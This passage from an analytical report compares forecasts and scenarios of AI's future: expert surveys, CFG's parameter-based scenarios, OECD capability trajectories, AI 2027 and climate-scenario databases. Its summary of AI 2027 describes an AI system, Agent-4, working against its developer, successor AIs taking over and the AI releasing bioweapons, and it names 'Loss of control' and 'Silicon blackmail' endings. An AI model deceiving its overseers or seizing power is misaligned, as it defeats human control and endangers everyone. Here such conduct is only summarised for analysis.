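Taken literally, "ever" fits none of these. Any constant yearly risk above zero adds up to near certainty over a long enough time, so a 10% chance over all time requires the yearly risk to eventually fall toward zero. The respondents may well have expected that, for instance if they thought most of the risk would come with the arrival of advanced AI, but they didn't say when the risk would fall.

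The 10% figure covers a broader event than the 3% figure, has no deadline and comes from different people, so the two also don't show that experts have become three times as worried. AI Impacts' own two surveys are a better guide to the trend, and they show concern rising.

A question's wording can affect forecasts even when the event stays the same. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as world GDP in some year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. It also asked for the chance of the same jump in GDP by 2100, without calling it transformative AI.

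| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same GDP growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI specialists | 15% | 5% |

The second column has a later deadline, so it should be at least as high as the first, but it is lower in every group. Most likely, many people treated the first question as being about AI's abilities and the second as being about economic growth, regardless of the definition. If a label can affect answers more than thirty extra years do, a catalogue of catastrophe forecasts needs to include the full question with every percentage.

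### Asking everyone about the same scenario

Two people who forecast different economic growth may disagree about how good AI will become or about how that AI would affect the economy, and we can't tell which from their growth forecasts alone. Karger and colleagues separated the two disagreements by asking several groups for forecasts under the same assumptions about AI.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. It described three levels of AI capability in 2030:

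- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy under each one and overall. The scenarios described what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how widely it would be adopted. On average, economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

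| Group | GDP growth 2045–2049, overall | GDP growth 2045–2049, if rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts are half a point apart overall and 1.8 points apart in the rapid scenario. The gap widens when both groups assume the same AI progress, which suggests that they don't disagree mainly about AI progress. The overall gap is smaller because both groups think rapid progress is unlikely.

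Karger and colleagues measured the same thing within each group by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
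| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from the uncertainty individual economists express in their own forecasts. About 98% of the disagreement among economists (16.1 out of 16.4) is about the consequences of AI progress, and the rest is about the progress itself.

The second figure is probably too low. The survey asked for full ranges only overall and for the rapid scenario, so the analysis had to merge slow and moderate progress. It therefore counts disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about consequences. But correcting this wouldn't reverse the result. A quarter of economists put the chance of slow progress at 16.8% or less and a quarter at 60% or more, but median growth is only 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate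 progress raises expected growth by about 0.26 points, which is small compared with the differences within scenarios.

A harder problem is that the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures something far beyond it. The respondents' written reasons suggest that they read the scenarios in broadly similar ways, but any differences in interpretation would also appear as disagreement about consequences.

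Cunningham had catalogued published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that people disagree about AI and not about economics. The two findings concern different people. Cunningham's catalogue includes models that assume nearly complete automation, while the survey's participants mostly expect growth close to its historical range. The survey may also have missed people with extreme views. About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group it had recruited for being well known. The questionnaire displayed historical data prominently, which may have moved answers closer to historical values.

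Some of the public argument does fit the survey's result. Moll and Imas think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they still expect growth of only 4–5%. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. They disagree with Amodei mostly about how quickly an economy can use what AI makes possible. Nobody has put the survey's three scenarios to the people behind the highest forecasts. Their answer for the slow scenario would be especially useful, because if they gave about 2%, as the economists did, Cunningham would be right about them.

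## Describing narrative scenarios with shared parameters

Karger and colleagues could compare economists with AI experts because everyone in their survey read the same three scenarios. Published scenarios each start from their own assumptions, but a cataloguer can make them easier to compare by describing each one with the same list of parameters. A parameter is a named assumption that can take different values, such as whether a treaty on AI exists.

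Authors also use parameters to decide which stories to write. The simplest method is to cross two parameters. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), for example, presents four futures for 2030 that depend on how far AI advances and how ready the workforce is.

Morphological analysis extends this to any number of factors, in five steps:

1. List the uncertain factors.
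2. List the values each factor can take.
3. Form every combination of values.
4. Remove the inconsistent combinations.
5. Group the rest into a few scenarios.

If there are k factors, and they can take v₁, v₂, …, vₖ values, the number of combinations is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ.

Two yes-or-no factors give 4 combinations, and nine give 2⁹ = 512. That is too many to write a useful story about each one, so the result depends heavily on the last two steps.

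### Choosing nine parameters

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis to build its five scenarios. The first step, as with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways in climate research, was to list what might drive the future. CFG looked for parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. It reports 25 of them, but its lists contain only 22.

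It then kept nine parameters, chosen to be as causally independent of each other as possible. It set aside ten as "upstream", because they matter mainly through their effects on the nine, and three as "downstream", because they largely follow from the nine. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan is upstream because it would cut the supply of chips and make an AI race more likely, while job loss is downstream because it depends on how autonomous AI becomes. This selection makes sense for generating stories, but anyone comparing scenarios by their effect on unemployment will need to add job loss back.

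| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably completes common office tasks of more than five steps on its own |
| Automated AI research | AI could make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Misuse guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
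| Narrow US lead | The top US developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| US–China race | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI |

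### What the exclusion rules remove

CFG lists four kinds of combination that it removed. The last column shows how many of the 512 remain after each removal.

| Rule | Combination removed | CFG's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment rule | No automated research and no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI stays weaker | 384 |
| Race rule | No automated research, but a US–China race | Governments would probably not race without very fast progress | 320 |
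| Front-runner rule | A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no agreement | The first two can't both be true without an agreement | 280 |
| Open-weight rule | Powerful open-weight models and no misuse guardrails | Other cases matter more for policy | 210 |

To check the total, group the parameters that share a rule:

- Automated research, alignment and the race have 5 permitted combinations. With automated research, the other two can take any of 4 combinations of values. Without it, alignment must be "yes" and the race "no".
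- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement have 8 − 1 = 7.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have 4 − 1 = 3.
- Useful agents appear in no rule, so both values remain.

The rules therefore leave

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

combinations and remove 302.

A combination that CFG left out isn't necessarily unlikely. CFG excluded powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because cases of misuse are more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Without the open-weight rule, 280 combinations would remain. CFG also based the alignment rule on relevance. With only the race and front-runner rules, which are about plausibility, 336 would remain, so CFG excluded 126 combinations only because it thought other cases mattered more.

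The alignment rule also has the odd effect that scalable alignment is solved in all 42 surviving combinations without automated research. CFG probably meant that whether alignment is solved makes little difference in those worlds. A third value, "not relevant", would have recorded this without implying that slow progress comes with a solution to one of the field's hardest problems.

### Testing the rules on known cases

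Two of the rules don't match the text around them. CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than a year in its list of parameters, but describes it as at least a year when explaining the front-runner rule.

The two definitions give different results if, for example, an American company is two years ahead of every competitor and there is no international agreement. Under the first definition, the US lead isn't narrow, so the rule keeps this combination. Under the second, the "narrow lead" parameter is "yes", so the rule removes the combination even though it is consistent. So the first definition must be the intended one.

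Even that definition fails when a Chinese company leads. If the company is two years ahead, the top American developer is literally "less than 1 year ahead" of it. The case then counts as both a narrow US lead and a clear front-runner, and the rule removes it unless there is an agreement. Changing the wording to "between zero and twelve months ahead" would fix this.

The open-weight rule has a more serious mismatch between its description and its code. CFG says it removed worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. But the code it gives is "Powerful open-weight models = 1, Guardrails against misuse = 0", and misuse is likely in a world without adequate guardrails. Taken literally, the code removes the cases CFG says it wanted to keep. CFG may have mistakenly written down the combination it kept.

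Correcting the code would replace 70 of the 210 with 70 others. The total would stay the same, because the rule removes one of four combinations either way, so a cataloguer who checked only the total would miss the change.

One of CFG's own stories points to the same problem. In "Decentralised mayhem", hackers strip the safeguards from a capable open-weight model and launch a wave of cyberattacks, which is the kind of world the code seems to exclude. The match isn't exact, because CFG's guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, while the safeguards that fail here belong to an open model. Coding one or two finished stories by hand before applying the rules to all 512 combinations would have exposed both the mismatch and the gap in the parameter's definition.

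### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The rules keep about two in five combinations. CFG then narrowed these much further by grouping them, aiming for no more than ten scenarios. The team looked for worlds that differed in kind, such as one in which US–China tensions escalate, and asked whether changing another parameter would alter the implications for policymakers. If it wouldn't, they folded the variation into another scenario. The methodology doesn't show which combinations went into which group, so outsiders can check the rules but can't reproduce the grouping.

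CFG then drafted ten narratives year by year. Some had the same early years, so it gave them a shared beginning and let them diverge at a critical event. The result is five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | Endings |
|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world |
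| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

Twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government took part in the review. CFG excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the group independent of commercial interests. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long rivalry, so "Arms race" now has an ending for each. CFG also rewrote an ending of "Take-off" to include a wider range of developers after Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models. The ten endings are therefore the result of a systematic search followed by months of judgement, not a representative sample of the 210 combinations.

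CFG also added two numerical series to each story: the computing power used in the largest training run, and a score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does machine-learning research. These make some comparisons easier than yes-or-no parameters do. For example, "Take-off" and *AI 2027* begin with nearly the same RE-Bench score, on a scale where 1 is the performance of a strong reference solution. CFG estimates a score of about 1.21 for "Take-off" at the end of 2025, and *AI 2027* has a score of 1.3 in early 2026.

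### Capability levels and survey weights

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four trajectories that differ only in what AI can do. It describes them using nine indicators, from language to robotics, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The paper also extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

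| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Indicator scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | 2–3 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 2–4 |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the 2025 rate | 24 days | 3–4 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | 4–5 |

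The paper uses information up to October 2025. By late 2026, AI often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the figure for "Progress Stalls" is already too low.

Nine indicators with five levels each would give 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations. Hobbs and colleagues narrow these down by assuming that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. They relax the assumption in eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI", in which systems are creative but poor at learning and remembering. The twelve resulting profiles are easy to compare because they use the same scales. But they don't specify who builds the AI, whether governments cooperate or whether the systems are safe. Policy appears only as one possible cause of faster or slower progress.

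The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines the two approaches. It sorts five scenarios into three capability trajectories, then distinguishes those within each trajectory by other uncertainties, including job displacement and global cooperation.

Neither CFG nor Hobbs and colleagues give their scenarios probabilities. Kyle Kilian's *AI Alternative Futures* proposes a way to add likelihood to the method. Kilian divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions, such as "fast takeoff". Survey respondents rank the conditions in each dimension by how plausible they are and by whether they would raise or lower risk. Kilian would average the rankings, check pairs of conditions for consistency, and use the k-means clustering algorithm to group similar results. The post describes the plan and recruits respondents, so there are no results yet.

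Kilian gives 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but the two figures don't match. With 14 dimensions, 47 conditions means nine dimensions with three and five with four:

3⁹ × 4⁵ = 20,155,392.

The published total is 3¹⁰ × 4⁴, which corresponds to 46 conditions. Kilian may have removed one condition and updated only one of the figures.

Checking pairs makes such large numbers of combinations manageable. With 47 conditions there are only 1,024 pairs from different dimensions, and ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. However, checking pairs misses conflicts that arise only among three parameters together. For example, CFG's front-runner rule allows any two of its three values together, but not all three.

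The survey weights have a similar limitation. Suppose respondents think fast progress and a treaty each have a 50% chance. The chance of both could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on whether fast progress makes a treaty more or less likely. Rankings of single conditions don't contain that information, so respondents would also have to judge at least the most important pairs.

### Four scenarios in one table

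CFG's parameters can also describe stories by other authors. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, rather than by starting with combinations. They began with the first few months and continued to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again many times. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Evidence emerges that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, and its successors eventually take over.

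The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, published AI Pathways, two scenarios written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the Tool AI pathway, people get many of the expected benefits of AGI from powerful, controllable systems that assist them and have limited ability to act on their own. The other, "d/acc", is about decentralised and defensive technology.

In the table below, "yes" means the parameter holds at some point in the story. "Probably" marks an inference from indirect evidence, and "not stated" means the text doesn't give enough evidence to decide. The Plateau column is based on the "A bright winter" ending, and the Tool AI column is based on Foresight's short summary of that pathway.

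| Parameter | *AI 2027*, race ending | CFG's Plateau | OECD's Progress Continues | Foresight's Tool AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | Yes | No | Yes | Probably no |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Misuse guardrails | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scalable alignment | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Narrow US lead | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
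| Clear front-runner | No | Probably no | Not stated | Not stated |
| Powerful open-weight models | Probably yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| US–China race | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Multilateral agreement | No | Probably no | Not stated | Not stated |

Twenty of the 36 cells are marked "not stated", and only the parameter for useful agents has a value in every column. *AI 2027* and Plateau can be compared on five parameters and differ on three. The many gaps for the OECD and Foresight scenarios partly reflect the choice of parameters. CFG wanted to cover geopolitics and competition between developers, whereas Hobbs and colleagues wanted to describe abilities. "Progress Accelerates", in which AI reaches human level in most cognitive abilities, would have almost the same column as "Progress Continues".

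Several of the cells for *AI 2027* required judgement. Automated research is one. In January 2027 of the story, AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress, but CFG's definition covers all of AI research and development. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If AI makes the first half m times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the overall speed-up is

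0.5 × m + 0.5.

Tripling the overall speed therefore requires m = 5. In the story, m is 4 in March and 25 by August, so the answer is "yes" under either reading, but the two dates differ by at least two months.

The "probably yes" in the open-weight cell is an inference. In the story's early 2026, an open-weight model matches one trained with 10²⁷ calculations, but *AI 2027* doesn't give the open-weight model's own training figure. It does say that the feared bioweapon attacks and massive disinformation never materialised. If the inference is right, *AI 2027* has powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. CFG says it left out that combination as less relevant to policy, so its set would have no place for one of the best-known AI scenarios.

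Coding CFG's Plateau shows the problem with the alignment rule. Automated research is coded "no", so the rule allows the scenario only if someone has found a scalable method of alignment. Nobody in the story does, so coding alignment as "no" would make CFG's rule exclude its own scenario. The coding also depends on the ending chosen, since "Decentralised mayhem" would change useful agents to "yes" and open-weight models to "probably yes".

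The columns also aren't independent evidence about the future. CFG lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, among the experts it consulted, along with Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper. Agreement between these scenarios may partly reflect conversations between their authors.

### What the table leaves out

The coded table does not record outcomes. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. The entry for misuse guardrails is still "yes", because the systems refuse malicious requests from people and the AI itself decides to attack. The coding is correct, but a reader who saw only that row might wrongly infer a good outcome.

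Yes-or-no values also hide differences of degree. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind. The AI Futures Project changed the gap to explore its effects, but both stories get "no" for a clear front-runner because CFG requires a one-year lead. Recording the lead in months would preserve the difference.

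Adding a start and end date to each parameter value would avoid false contradictions in scenarios that change over time. In the race ending, OpenBrain is only two or three months ahead of China in 2027. In 2029 the US and China replace their AIs with a single, jointly designed system that has no rival, which a coder could reasonably count as a clear front-runner. The column would then contain a front-runner, a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement, and CFG's rule would reject that combination as impossible. The story is consistent, though, because the narrow lead is in 2027 and the front-runner appears in 2029.

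The same applies to Tool AI. In a comment on Foresight's announcement, someone involved in the project explained that most people saw it as an interim solution that would leave time to prepare for AGI. If the entry for agents is only "no", readers can't tell whether it means a ten-year delay or a permanent ban.

**Causes.** In "A bright winter", nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon, which CFG attributes to the technical limits of biological models and better control of the biological supply chain. Guardrails may or may not have helped, so a coder who entered "yes" for guardrails because the outcome was good would credit the wrong policy. The trajectories by Hobbs and colleagues are even less specific about causes, because a stall could result from technical limits, falling investment, public caution or regulation, and a government can choose only some of these.

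**Probability.** None of the four scenarios has an overall probability. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided against it so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it. Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty was too great to assign probabilities, although their experts expected performance that matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues".

*AI 2027* is harder to classify because its title includes a date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. A catalogue entry should therefore record 2027 as the mode, not the median.

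**Purpose.** Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) show in *Scenarios in Computing Research* that people use scenarios for many different purposes. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's library for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025, and kept 59 of the 555 results. Of those 59, 21 were mainly about AI, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

The authors of the 59 papers used scenarios for five main purposes:

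- to learn what people need and value;
- to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures;
- to provoke ethical reflection;
- to anticipate threats and risks;
- to explore how people might see a technology, and how it might affect them, before its launch.

The list of purposes doesn't include accurate prediction. The review covers academic computing papers, not think tank reports, so it can't show how common each purpose is among scenarios like CFG's. Barnett and colleagues found no standard terminology. They needed twelve search terms, from "scenario building" to "speculative fiction", and 183 of the 436 records they rejected at the first stage mentioned scenarios but weren't about scenario building. Many of these used the word for something else, such as a set of test conditions for a self-driving car.

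Barnett and colleagues cite an older distinction that would work well as a catalogue field. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a particular goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", so the scenario is predictive even though it is a story. The CFG and OECD scenarios are exploratory. Tool AI falls between exploratory and normative. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the pathways as neither predictions nor endorsements, but the project aimed to show what it would take to steer AI in different directions.

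The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is clearly normative. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they do so through a verified deal, and the economy still roughly doubles every year. That deal alone wouldn't count as a multilateral agreement under CFG's definition, which requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the EU. A coder could therefore enter "no" for the treaty parameter even though the scenario depends on a treaty.

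Four of the six authors listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum also wrote *AI 2027*. The group's members thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, while 2040 is when they think superintelligence should arrive. A cataloguer who took dates from the two titles would wrongly conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

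## Running different authors' assumptions through a common framework

A table of coded scenarios shows which assumptions differ, but not how much each difference affects the result. Measuring that requires changing one assumption, keeping the others fixed and recalculating. Climate researchers use shared tools for this, and some AI forecasters have begun to build their own. The tools vary in what authors have to agree on before using them.

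| What authors share | What can still differ | Where people do this |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting format | Inputs and models | Climate scenario databases |
| Inputs | Models | Climate model comparisons |
| A model | Inputs | Some AI timeline models |

### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five stories about how societies might develop this century. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, explains them in an annex on scenarios. The stories differ in how hard it is to cut emissions and how hard it is to adapt to a changed climate.

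| Pathway | Story | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Low | High |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low |

Researchers have translated each story into projections of population, education, economic growth and urbanisation. An SSP has no figures for energy use, emissions or climate policy, so modelling teams complete the scenario by adding them with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and land use to emissions. The teams also choose a target for radiative forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre) in 2100. SSP1-1.9, for example, combines the sustainability story with a target of 1.9.

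Model comparison means running several models on the same inputs. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*, analyses 126 scenarios that six teams produced from the SSPs. Five stories, six forcing levels (counting "no target" as one) and six models could give

5 × 6 × 6 = 180 scenarios,

so 54 are missing. The IPCC's chart of the combinations separates those that proved infeasible from those that nobody tried. A catalogue of AI scenarios should do the same, since "impossible" and "not considered" are very different reasons for an empty cell.

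Shared inputs also help researchers see which results depend on the choice of model. Every model produced a pathway that limited warming to 1.5°C under SSP1, and none did under SSP3. The SSP3 result therefore doesn't depend on which of these models is used, but it does partly follow from the scenario's story, in which rival regions don't cooperate.

### From submission to assessment

A database can collect scenarios with different inputs as long as they share a format, whereas a model comparison requires teams to agree on inputs. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC drew on a database hosted by IIASA (2022), a research institute in Austria. Teams could submit scenarios from September 2019 to July 2021, using a common data template. Each scenario had to come from a peer-reviewed paper or a report that the IPCC accepted. The database has 3,131 scenarios from 188 modelling frameworks, including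 national and sectoral ones.

The IPCC then vetted the global scenarios by checking whether their figures for recent emissions and energy use were reasonable. Kikstra (2022) gives the number of scenarios at each stage, and the IPCC describes the final 1,202 as those with enough information to assess warming.

| Stage | Global scenarios |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 2,266 |
| Passed vetting | About three quarters, or roughly 1,700 |
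| Also had enough information to assess warming | 1,202 |

Before calculating temperatures, the authors harmonised the scenarios by adjusting their starting values to match historical data. There is more than one way to do this. Suppose a model has the world emitting 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, when the true figure is 40, and emissions then fall in a straight line to zero in 2060. Multiplying every year by 40/42 corrects the start and keeps the zero in 2060. Subtracting 2 billion tonnes from every year also corrects the start, but emissions reach zero in 2058. Both corrections are defensible, so a catalogue should record which one it used.

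Harmonisation can make old scenarios more accurate as well as easier to compare. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests scenarios from the database as forecasts of renewable energy and finds that correcting their initial values greatly reduces their bias.

Some teams hadn't reported every greenhouse gas, so the authors filled the gaps using relationships between gases in the other scenarios. Like the 2030 probability that Epoch AI inferred for Karnofsky, these numbers didn't come from the original authors. A common template doesn't guarantee sensible numbers. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* leaves out five scenarios because they report negative total investment costs for solar power.

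### Why a share of scenarios is not a probability

The IPCC organised scenario development until its Fourth Assessment Report. Research teams now develop scenarios independently, and the IPCC assesses what they submit. Submission is voluntary, so teams that produce many scenarios have more influence on the totals. According to CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, teams submitted results from more than 50 models, but two thirds of the emissions scenarios come from four models and about half come from a single study.

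Suppose one team submits six nearly identical scenarios that reach net-zero emissions in 2095, and four other teams submit one scenario each, with dates of 2060, 2065, 2070 and 2080. The median date is 2095, and 60% of the scenarios reach net zero after 2090. That 60% reflects how many scenarios one team submitted and does not measure how likely a late date is. If the six near-copies count as one scenario, the median falls to 2070.

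The same thing happens in the real database. In *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025), Sognnaes and Peters found that the model with the most scenarios considerably affects several of the IPCC's main results, including how far emissions fall by 2030 and how fast fossil fuel use declines in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C.

The co-chairs of the IPCC's working groups wrote in IPCC (2023), a workshop report without formal IPCC endorsement, that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". When the IPCC comments on likelihood in its annex, it uses evidence from outside the database. It considers emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 unlikely because many countries now have climate policies, not because few teams submitted such scenarios.

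Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, try to correct the imbalance. They give each scenario the weight

w = R × Q / D.

R measures how relevant the scenario is to the question, and Q measures its quality. Both run from 0 to 1. D is at least 1 and increases when the database contains many similar scenarios, so each of the six near-copies in the invented example would have a D of about 6. When Beath and colleagues adjusted for similarity, the median year for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved earlier:

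| Scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | Number | Median, unweighted | Median, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97 | 2098 | 2088 |
| Those that reach net-zero greenhouse gases this century | 50 | 2071 | 2068 |

Much of the ten-year shift in the first row comes from where the median falls. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century, so the median scenario, the 49th, is the second-latest of those 50. In the decades before 2098, fewer than one scenario per year reaches net zero on average, so a modest change in weights can move the median by many years. The three-year shift in the second row is a better indication of how much the weighting changes the typical net-zero date among scenarios that reach it.

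Beath and colleagues warn that weighting scenarios gives more influence to unusual ones, including unrealistic ones, and can't represent futures nobody has modelled. People could also choose weights that favour the story they prefer. Sognnaes and Peters likewise conclude that weighting by model or study isn't a straightforward solution.

A database of AI scenarios would have similar problems, perhaps more severe ones, because a few groups write many of the best-known scenarios. Reporting results with and without the largest contributor's scenarios would be a simple check.

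Climate scientists are continuing with the database approach. Scenario Compass' *Contribution to IPCC AR7* asks teams to submit scenarios for the next assessment to an open community database, where users can filter them by warming, technology, policy and socioeconomic assumptions. The scientists making this request are acting independently of the IPCC.

### Adding AI to climate scenarios

AI could change the population, growth and technology assumptions behind the SSPs. In 2024, Carlsen and colleagues argued in *One Earth* that climate researchers should integrate AI into the pathways. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's summary of their case, AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and might quickly make current scenarios obsolete.

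The more recent paper *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate, but not to the SSPs. It compares a future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which the effect is comparable to that of an industrial revolution. The figures below assume weak climate policy.

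| Assumption about AI | Yearly growth in GDP per person by 2100 | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | Extra warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 61.8 billion tonnes | None |
| Like earlier information technology | 2.1% | 76.2 billion tonnes | 0.1°C |
| Like an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 111.1 billion tonnes | 0.8°C |

Because everything else in the model stays the same, the 0.7°C difference between the two results comes from the assumptions about AI. AI could also reduce emissions by making other activities more efficient, but Ye and colleagues calculate that it would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28% in the first future and 90% in the second to offset the emissions it adds.

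These results come from a single model, and another model might give a different answer. Even in the faster future, growth in 2100 is 4.1%, far below the 30% a year that Epoch AI's GATE model produces for 2035. A climate framework that treated 4.1% as the upper limit would exclude the most extreme economic scenarios that AI researchers discuss.

### The AI Futures Model

Timeline models can also disagree simply because their starting values come from different years. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with his settings. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

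The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, goes further than updating data. It lets forecasters enter their own assumptions into the same calculation, and anyone can do this on a public website. The model divides progress into three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding, which makes it an Automated Coder.
2. AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it can replace the company's researchers.
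3. AI improves itself without human researchers. In some runs it reaches superintelligence within months, and in others progress fades until more computing power is available.

The first stage extends a trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured in the length of coding task that AI can complete. The model uses the length, in human working time, at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The main parameters are:

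| Parameter | Question for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | How long does it currently take for the task length to double? |
| Required task length | How long a task must AI handle before it can replace all of a company's coders? |
| Shape of the trend | Does each doubling take less time than the one before? |
| Computing power and staff | How fast will these grow at the leading company? |
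| Effect of automated coding | How much does it speed up research when computing power for experiments is limited? |
| Research taste | How quickly does AI get better at choosing and interpreting experiments? |
| Difficulty of new ideas | How much more research does each further improvement require? |

Forecasters can give ranges instead of single values. The model then runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and the results form a probability distribution.

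In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues published new values after METR revised its measurements and newly tested models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the required task length because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

| | Kokotajlo, before | Kokotajlo, after | Lifland, before | Lifland, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
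| Required task length | 3 years | 1 year | No change given | No change given |
| Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

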